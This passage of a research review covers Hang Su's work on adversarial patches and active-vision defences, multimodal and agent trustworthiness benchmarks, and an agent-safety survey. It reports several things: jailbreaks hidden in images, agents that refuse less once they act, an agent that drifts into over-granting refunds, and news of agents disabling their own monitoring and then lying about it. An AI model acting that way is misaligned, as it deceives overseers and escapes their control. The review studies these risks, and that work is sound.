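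Dong and colleagues conclude that motion corruptions do the most harm. The group averages on nuScenes support this, but mainly because of motion compensation errors, which reduced CenterPoint's score by 81%, compared with 25% for fast-moving objects. A narrowed lidar field of view was almost as damaging, but most other sensor faults were mild, so the average for sensor faults doesn't show this. The results for individual corruptions are more useful for choosing a car's sensors than the averages for the five groups.

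Systems that combine sensors also differ in which sensor they depend on. Noise in the images lowered the score of the detector FUTR3D by 12.9% and that of TransFusion by only 2.5%. But with motion compensation errors, FUTR3D scored 31.9 and TransFusion 9.0.

Weather mattered much less on nuScenes than on KITTI. The researchers think this is because the nuScenes data already include bad weather such as rain. Yet robustness hardly improved when they tried several standard ways of varying the training data. Results in simulated weather were consistent with those on real bad-weather data. The benchmark mostly applies problems one at a time, though, while real roads can combine several. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) later provided a similar benchmark for systems that combine lidar and cameras.

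### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that makes a vision system fail when it is in view. It might be on a pair of glasses or a billboard. The attacker looks for the pattern p that causes the most error on average over many camera positions s:

max over p of E[ L(f(A(o, p; s)), y) ]

Here, o is the clean view from position s, and A adds the patch to it in the correct perspective. The patch can have any colours, so its size is the main limit. Averaging over positions keeps the patch effective as the camera moves. The translation-invariant attack similarly averaged over shifted copies of a picture.

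Most defences either look for the patch in a single picture and remove it, or train the network on patched pictures. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, with Su as fifth of six authors, let the system look again from another angle. In face recognition it works as follows:

1. The camera takes a picture, which may contain a patch.
2. A perception model combines the picture with its belief, a running summary of the earlier views. It then updates the belief and gives an answer.
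3. A policy model uses the new belief to decide how far to turn the camera horizontally and vertically.
4. The camera takes another picture from there. By default the system uses up to four steps.

In theory, the ideal policy chooses the view that most reduces uncertainty about the answer y, given the old belief b and the new picture o:

H(y | b) − H(y | b, o)

If the system considers two identities equally likely, its uncertainty is 1 bit. A camera movement that would shift the probabilities to 90% and 10% would reduce the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, while one that would shift them to 60% and 40% would reduce it only to 0.97 bits, so the policy should choose the first movement. Because a good patch makes the system confident in a wrong answer, the system also compares its answers with the correct ones during training.

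Training took place in a simulator that generated 3D faces and could calculate how a small turn of the camera would change the error. The training patches were random noise, so that the system would not learn a defense specific to one attack.

The authors tested ordinary accuracy on 2,000 pairs of faces and robustness on 100 pairs, with patches covering 8% of the picture. A dodging attack uses the patch to stop the system from recognising someone, while an impersonation attack uses it to make the person pass for somebody else. The attacks included the momentum method and Face3DAdv, an attack Su co-wrote that makes patches work from different angles.

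The table gives accuracy without an attack, followed by attack success rates. "Adaptive" is the worst result from attackers who knew the defence. Three of the competing defences try to clean the image, and the versions of PatchZero and Segment and Complete shown here were also trained on patches generated by attacks. The last row is the 2025 version of the defence.

| Defence | Accuracy | Dodging, Face3DAdv | Dodging, adaptive | Impersonation, Face3DAdv | Impersonation, adaptive |
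|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 89.0% | 100.0% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 83.5% | 77.9% | 78.9% | 30.6% | 48.8% |
| Segment and Complete | 80.6% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 22.1% | 51.7% |
| PatchZero | 85.9% | 20.4% | 98.0% | 27.3% | 99.0% |
| Embodied Active Defense | 90.5% | 13.7% | 22.1% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| Reinforcement learning version | 89.0% | 13.5% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

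Extra views alone did not stop Face3DAdv impersonation, which still succeeded 77% of the time when an ordinary recogniser combined views from random positions. Adding the perception model with its running belief cut this to 31%, adding the learned camera policy cut it to 11%, and training with noise patches cut it to 7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the system combined the views, though choosing good views also helped a lot.

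The tests with informed attackers were fairly thorough. One attack optimised the patch over random camera movements. Others tried to corrupt the belief or keep the camera still, and another followed gradients through all four steps. This last attack used the most information about the defence, but it achieved a dodging success rate of only 15.8%, compared with 22.1% for the attack using random movements. In the group's 2020 benchmark, a similar pattern was a sign of misleading gradients, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the gradients here may have vanished or exploded. A better attack might therefore exceed 22.1%, which is already uncertain by several percentage points because the test used only 100 pairs.

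They also tested the defence on 360 simulated street scenes with billboard patches designed to hide vehicles from a detector. The patches lowered the detector's mean average precision from 46.6 to between 30.6 and 34.2. Moving the camera raised it to about 39, recovering roughly half of the loss, while the best competing defence reached 36 to 38. These detection results do not include an adaptive attack.

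### The reinforcement learning version

The original policy considered only the next view and often sent the camera back to angles it had already tried. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues trained the system to do well over a whole sequence of views, using a new objective that penalises errors and uncertainty in the final answer. Su and Zhu are the paper's corresponding authors.

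The policy now learns by trial and error, and receives a reward after each movement:

rₜ = L(ŷₜ₋₁, y) − γ · L(ŷₜ, y)

Here ŷₜ is the answer at step t, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1. With γ = 1, a movement that cuts the loss from 2.0 to 0.5 gives a reward of 1.5, while going back to a useless angle gives almost none. Because this method needs no gradients through the simulator, the team could use ordinary driving simulators. The method also let them extend the sequence from 4 steps to 16.

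They also changed the training patches, replacing random noise with patches made in advance by a gradient attack on the underlying vision network. They still describe the defence as independent of the attacker's method. But because it has now trained on attack-made patches, its results are weaker evidence than before that it can handle unfamiliar attacks.

On faces, the moving camera's main improvement was against adaptive attacks, which are made by attackers who know about the defence (see the table above). The next task was to classify 3D scans of real objects, with a patch over 20% of the object's front view. Ordinary attacks on the moving camera succeeded 2% to 4% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded 29.0% of the time. The adaptive attack succeeded 45.1% of the time against the next-best defence, DIFFender, which Su co-developed and which uses a diffusion model to clean the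 image.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the team put patches on the sides of 41 vehicles. The undefended detector's average precision fell from 81.0 to between 28.5 and 38.9, while the defended one stayed at 82.0 or above under all four attacks. The defended detector scored 83.2 on clean scenes, so the extra views probably help even without a patch. These results are hard to interpret because the main ones again include no attacker who knew the defence, and the result for 3D objects suggests that such an attacker would do much better.

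Yang and colleagues present the method as suitable for complex real-world tasks, but the main experiments in both papers used simulated or rendered scenes. A car approaching a hazard may not have time for 16 looks, and it cannot freely circle another vehicle. The method seems better suited to a security camera on a swivel or a robot with a wrist camera. ViewFool's phone experiment was small, but it tested real objects with a real camera.

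### Robot control models

Su has also co-written papers on models that control robots. *RDT-1B* (2024) presents a diffusion model that learns from demonstrations to carry out instructions with two robot arms. *Motus* (2025) combines image and language understanding, video generation and action prediction in one model. It reports improvements of 11% to 48% over earlier models on real robots. *RDT2* (2026) aims for a model that needs no further training to work on a new robot, in a new scene, with new objects and instructions. The team ran up to 1,000 trials to get reliable figures.

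Robustness to unfamiliar settings, such as a new kitchen, differs from robustness to someone trying to make the robot fail. The main experiments in *RDT2* cover generalisation, the effect of more data and larger models, comparisons with other systems, and the contribution of each part of the training, but not safety or resistance to attack. The conclusions of *RDT-1B* and *Motus* also report only gains in ability and generalisation.

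*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) surveys the risks to models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. An attacker can tamper with the training data or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Once the robot is running, the attacker can use adversarial patches, misleading combinations of images and text, instructions that get around its safety rules, or inputs that make it freeze. The open problems it lists include defences that work in the physical world and standard safety tests.

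dblp lists a 2024 conference paper Su co-wrote on attacks against robots that use language models to make decisions. Judging by their titles, his later robot papers up to April 2026 are mostly about control, apart from the reinforcement learning defence. Lingxuan Wu has worked on both defence and control, as first author of *Embodied Active Defense* and as a contributor to RDT-1B and RDT2. A simple first experiment would be to repeat the RDT2 trials with a printed adversarial patch on the table in front of the robot.

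## Trustworthiness tests and built-in safety for large models and agents, 2023–2026

Su and his co-authors have also tested multimodal models for failures other than poor robustness, such as inventing facts, giving harmful advice and leaking personal data. In later tests, the models operated a browser or a phone. Su was the first author of a 2025 survey of agents, which are models that plan, keep memory and act through tools. The survey argues that agents need safety built into how they make decisions.

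### MultiTrust

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTrust*, tested 21 multimodal models on 32 tasks, using about 23,000 pairs of images and text. Yichi Zhang and Yinpeng Dong led the project, and Su is the eleventh of 13 authors. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended the benchmark to 30 models, seven of them proprietary. Both versions divide trustworthiness into five aspects:

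| Aspect | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Recognising objects, answering questions about visual illusions |
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests, including ones written inside an image |
| Robustness | Describing adversarial examples and pictures from unusual sensors |
| Fairness | Responding to stereotypes, judging people's competence for a job from photographs |
| Privacy | Spotting private details in a picture, keeping personal data secret |

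For tasks with fixed answers, the score is usually accuracy. For open-ended answers, the team measured how often a model refused or how often an attack succeeded, and often used another model as the judge. On a sample of answers, GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.91. The 2025 version converts all results to a scale of 0 to 100 and averages ten scores, two for each aspect.

The most original part of the benchmark takes tasks that need only text and adds a picture. In one privacy task, the conversation contains personal information, such as passwords, and the user then asks for it. The model should refuse. The irrelevant pictures were random noise, blocks of colour and ordinary photographs. The table shows how often three models refused:

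| Model | Text only | With an irrelevant picture | With a relevant picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 38.0% | 27.9% | 13.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.0% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 100.0% | 66.8% | 24.0% |

A picture of random noise is no reason to reveal a password, so the drop suggests that whatever made these models refuse in text did not carry over reliably to conversations with images.

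Training on images may also weaken safety. MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 are both built on Llama 2, a language model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. MiniGPT-4 leaves Llama 2's parameters unchanged, while mPLUG-Owl2 trains them further. Of the two, mPLUG-Owl2 was much better at identifying risks in pictures (81% against 43%). But it refused only 14.5% of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules) written inside an image, compared with 79.5% for MiniGPT-4. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

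Zhang and colleagues got some models to comply with harmful requests without a jailbreak, by putting them in images. This worked 71% of the time against InternLM-XC2 and 80% against LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4V and Claude 3 refused nearly all malicious requests.

Adversarial examples also cut most models' accuracy at describing simple objects from over 90% to under 20%. Two models with unusual vision components did better, probably because the attack transferred poorly to them. The researchers warn that this advantage could vanish if attackers included the same components in their substitute models.

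In the 2025 ranking, GPT-4V came first with 78.3, ahead of the newer GPT-4o in third place. The best released open model, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 66.3. More capable models tended to be more trustworthy, with a correlation of 0.69, but capability left much of the variation in trustworthiness unexplained. The newest proprietary models in the ranking date from 2024 and are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

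### Training a model to reason about risk

The 2025 paper also tested eight ways of making a model more trustworthy, using the small open model LLaVA-1.5-7B. None improved trustworthiness in every respect. The most effective, VLGuard, trains the model on about 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. It nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks, but the model often began its answers with "I'm sorry" even when the risk was low.

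Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to write out reasoning about the possible risks in each VLGuard example, and placed it before the original answer. They call the method RESA. The version trained with this reasoning scored 70.0 on basic perception, compared with 66.1 for the version trained on the same safety examples with direct answers. The reasoning version still refused at least 98.75% of jailbreaks. The comparison is well controlled and suggests that reasoning reduces the damage safety training does to other abilities.

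It does not remove the damage. The highest-scoring version, RESA-R, also replaces the model's vision component with one trained to resist adversarial examples:

| Score (0–100) | Original model | VLGuard | RESA-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and reasoning | 54.1 | 48.0 | 41.7 |
| Resisting misleading input | 48.4 | 38.8 | 32.6 |
| Unusual kinds of input | 74.1 | 75.5 | 59.8 |
| Adversarial attacks | 28.5 | 34.4 | 76.0 |
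| Jailbreaks | 37.4 | 97.6 | 99.0 |
| Preventing privacy leaks | 26.8 | 75.2 | 92.4 |
| Average of all ten scores | 48.5 | 67.4 | 69.7 |

RESA-R had a higher average score than every open model in the ranking, but it became worse at understanding pictures. Its average is high because safety, fairness and privacy account for six of the ten scores, and the right response in most of those tasks is to refuse. Another version keeps the original vision component and adds 10,000 ordinary examples with reasoning. It averages only 66.3, but its perception score of 54.5 matches the original model's, so it seems better for most purposes.

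There is also some doubt about what the model learned, because GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for answers that were already fixed. In one training example, the user asks to share a picture of a book about the Middle East peace process. The reasoning lists ways this might cause harm, and the model refuses. Such training may teach a model to weigh risks, or just to produce reasons for refusing.

### Agents that operate websites and phones

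In *MLA-Trust*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models that act as well as answer, running 13 of them as agents on 34 tasks involving websites and phone apps, including Amazon, Twitter, GitHub and email. Su is the sixth of the seven authors. On the web, the agent receives a screenshot and the page's underlying structure, describes its next step in words, and turns the description into a click or typed text. It repeats this with each updated page until it finishes the task.

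The benchmark keeps truthfulness, safety and privacy from MultiTrust and adds controllability, which means doing what the user asked and no more. An agent could fail on controllability by buying an extra item or acting on a wrong guess about a vague request. GPT-4o, the best model overall, did more than the user wanted in 11% of tests with a recording app and 34% of tests with email.

To see whether acting made the models less safe, the researchers built matching tests in which they only had to answer. The models refused harmful requests at the following rates:

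| Model | Answering | Acting as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 86.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 57.8% |

Refusals fell sharply at the first action, which is evidence that a model's safety training can weaken without a long sequence of steps. Longer sequences may bring other problems.

The size of the effect is less certain. GPT-4o's 70.2% is higher than its refusal rate on all but one of the individual safety tasks, so it can't be their average, and the comparison probably covers only some of them. An agent that doesn't refuse a harmful task may also fail to complete it, since GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary shopping tasks was only 56%.

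Yang and colleagues suggest that safety-trained models respond more to harmful words than to harmful actions. Their results are mixed. Under jailbreaks, GPT-4o refused to write harmful social media posts 70% of the time but refused to take harmful actions on a shopping site only 45% of the time. Without jailbreaks, however, it refused to publish offensive posts (72%) more often than to compose harmful ones (39%).

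The five proprietary models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranked highest, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL ranked last. All 13 models date from early 2025 or before. The gap between answering and acting may differ in current models, which can complete much longer tasks.

### The 2025 survey and intrinsic safety

Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* why agents that take actions are riskier than chatbots that only answer questions. If a chatbot invents a file name, the user gets a wrong answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake might delete the wrong file. Agents can also store a mistake in memory and use it again later. Su and Zhu are the corresponding authors.

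The survey adapts a scale from Google DeepMind to describe five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent can do | Example | Typical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Partial | Follow fixed rules, with no memory | A chatbot that answers common questions | Predictable errors |
| 2. Conditional | Plan limited tasks with some memory | Siri, Alexa | Hidden or misleading instructions |
| 3. High | Plan, remember and use tools | AutoGPT | Tool misuse, poisoned memory |
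| 4. Quasi-full | Review its behaviour and change its strategy | Reflexion | Exploiting flaws in its goals, reinforcing its own mistakes |
| 5. Full | Pursue lasting goals in any domain | None yet; the authors cite the film *Her* | Appearing aligned while pursuing other goals |

One example is a customer service agent that reviews each conversation afterwards. It learns that refunds end disputes quickly, and eventually gives refunds to people who shouldn't get them. The agent changed its own strategy without being attacked, and the change made sense given what it was measuring.

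The scale defines agents at Level 5, its top level, as aligned with human values, yet their main risk is that they only seem aligned. This is a flaw because a fully autonomous agent with bad goals, the case people most need to plan for, has no clear place on the scale.

Su and colleagues see a tension among autonomy, controllability and robustness. They argue that the more an agent does without supervision, the harder it is for people to understand, check or override it, and that making it more robust often adds complexity, which also makes it harder to oversee. They support this with examples but do not measure it. The drop in refusals in MLA-Trust fits the claim about autonomy but is not evidence for or against the claim about robustness.

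From this they conclude that safety must be intrinsic, coming from how the agent itself reasons and decides. Agents should predict what could go wrong, consider human values and regulate their own behaviour. The 2020 argument for third-generation AI also placed the remedy inside the system. They still leave room for access controls and filters, saying that agents should not depend "solely" on them. RESA is the closest the group has come to testing the idea, but it tested a model that answers questions, not an agent.

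### R2A2

The survey proposes a design called the Reflective Risk-Aware Agent Architecture, or R2A2. A language model proposes actions based on what the agent perceives and remembers. A world model predicts what each action would lead to and estimates its reward and risk. A constraint filter blocks unsafe actions. After the agent acts, a reflection component looks for mistakes and adjusts the agent's strategy. People supply the instructions and feedback.

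The mathematical basis is a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made over time. The agent tries to collect as much reward R as possible while keeping the expected total cost C within a budget d:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, and γ gives later steps less weight. There can be several kinds of cost, such as privacy leaks and wasted resources, each with its own budget. With one kind, the agent chooses the action with the largest value of

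Q_R + λ · (d − Q_C)

and then updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (Q_C − d))

Q_R and Q_C are the estimated reward and cost of the action, and λ is the weight given to risk. λ rises when the agent chooses an action whose cost is over the budget and falls when the cost is under it, and η sets how fast. Because λ · d is the same for every action, the agent is comparing actions by Q_R − λ · Q_C.

Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the same choice between two actions, and each choice is separate from the others. Let d = 2 and η = 1, with λ starting at 0. The risky action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and the safe one has a reward of 6.5 and a cost of 1.

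| Choice | λ | Risky action's score | Safe action's score | Chosen | Cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6.5 | Risky | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8.5 | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 7.5 | Risky | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 9.5 | Safe | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 8.5 | Safe | 1 | 1 |

After the fifth choice, λ returns to 1, its value before the third choice, so the agent repeats the last three choices forever. Their costs are 4, 1 and 1, an average of 2. The agent stays within its budget in the long run, even though every third action costs twice the budget.

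This works for resources like computing time, where using less later makes up for using more now, but it handles irreversible actions badly. If the risky action publishes customers' medical records, two careful actions afterwards don't make them private again. Expected costs hide rare disasters too, since a 1% chance of a cost of 200 also has an expected cost of 2.

The constraint filter is therefore essential, because it can stop a single action regardless of the average. If it blocked any action with a cost above 3, the agent in the example would always choose the safe action, and its average reward would fall from about 7.7 to 6.5. The survey does not give a formula for the filter or explain where to set the limit.

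The filter also depends on accurate cost estimates. If the world model gives a dangerous deletion a cost of only 1, the agent will proceed and the filter won't stop it. Su and colleagues say that their rule converges to a nearly safe strategy under standard mathematical conditions, but that doesn't help if the estimated costs are wrong. The survey proposes the design but reports no experiments with it. None of Su's later papers listed on dblp by April 2026 mentions R2A2 in its title.

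### Safeguards outside the model

The same weakness is an argument for external safeguards. An attacker who deceives an agent about what it is doing may also deceive it about how dangerous that is. A limit enforced by other software does not depend on the agent's judgement, so an agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, even if an attacker persuades it to try. Engineers can also check a permission or a spending limit much more easily than a neural network's reasoning.

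However, some external safeguards are weak. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked three language models with full knowledge of their defences, which included an input filter and added safety instructions. None of the four non-random defences withstood more than 2% of the attacks, while randomised ones withstood over 60%, probably partly because randomness hindered the attack. (dblp's 2025 record of the paper lists Su as an author, but a later revision does not.) Su has co-written several other papers on jailbreaks and defences against them.

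Permissions have a different limitation, since an agent can do harm with access it legitimately needs, as when an assistant with permission to send email sends the wrong one. No list of rules will cover every such case, so the agent's own judgement still matters. Su and colleagues accept much of the case for external safeguards and call for external vetoes, isolated test environments and ways to undo actions. The sensible division is to put hard external limits on irreversible actions and rely on the agent's judgement within those limits.

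By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The breach seems to fit what the survey calls tool misuse and privileged access, which it predicts from level 3.

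Two other cases are closer to level 4, where the survey expects agents to find ways around their rules. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied it. The survey lists deception among the risks at higher levels, but OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence and that it had no satisfying explanation for it.

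Better judgement might have prevented the monitoring cases, which supports the argument for intrinsic safety. But an agent that wrongly treats an action as permitted could easily give it a low risk score too. The more immediate problem was that the agents had access to the monitoring, because a safeguard isn't external to an agent that can switch it off.

### Standards work and public statements

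Su chairs a standards group on generative models at IEEE SA, the standards body of the engineering association IEEE. The group is developing IEEE 7018, a framework for reducing security risks and privacy leaks when organisations develop, deploy and use such models. It will also cover ways to measure transparency and explainability. IEEE approved the project on 29 June 2023. In May 2026 the project's page still listed it as active, not as an approved standard.

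The views on AI safety attributed to Su here are positions he shares with his co-authors, since they come from joint papers rather than his own talks or interviews. He co-wrote the case for intrinsic safety with six others.
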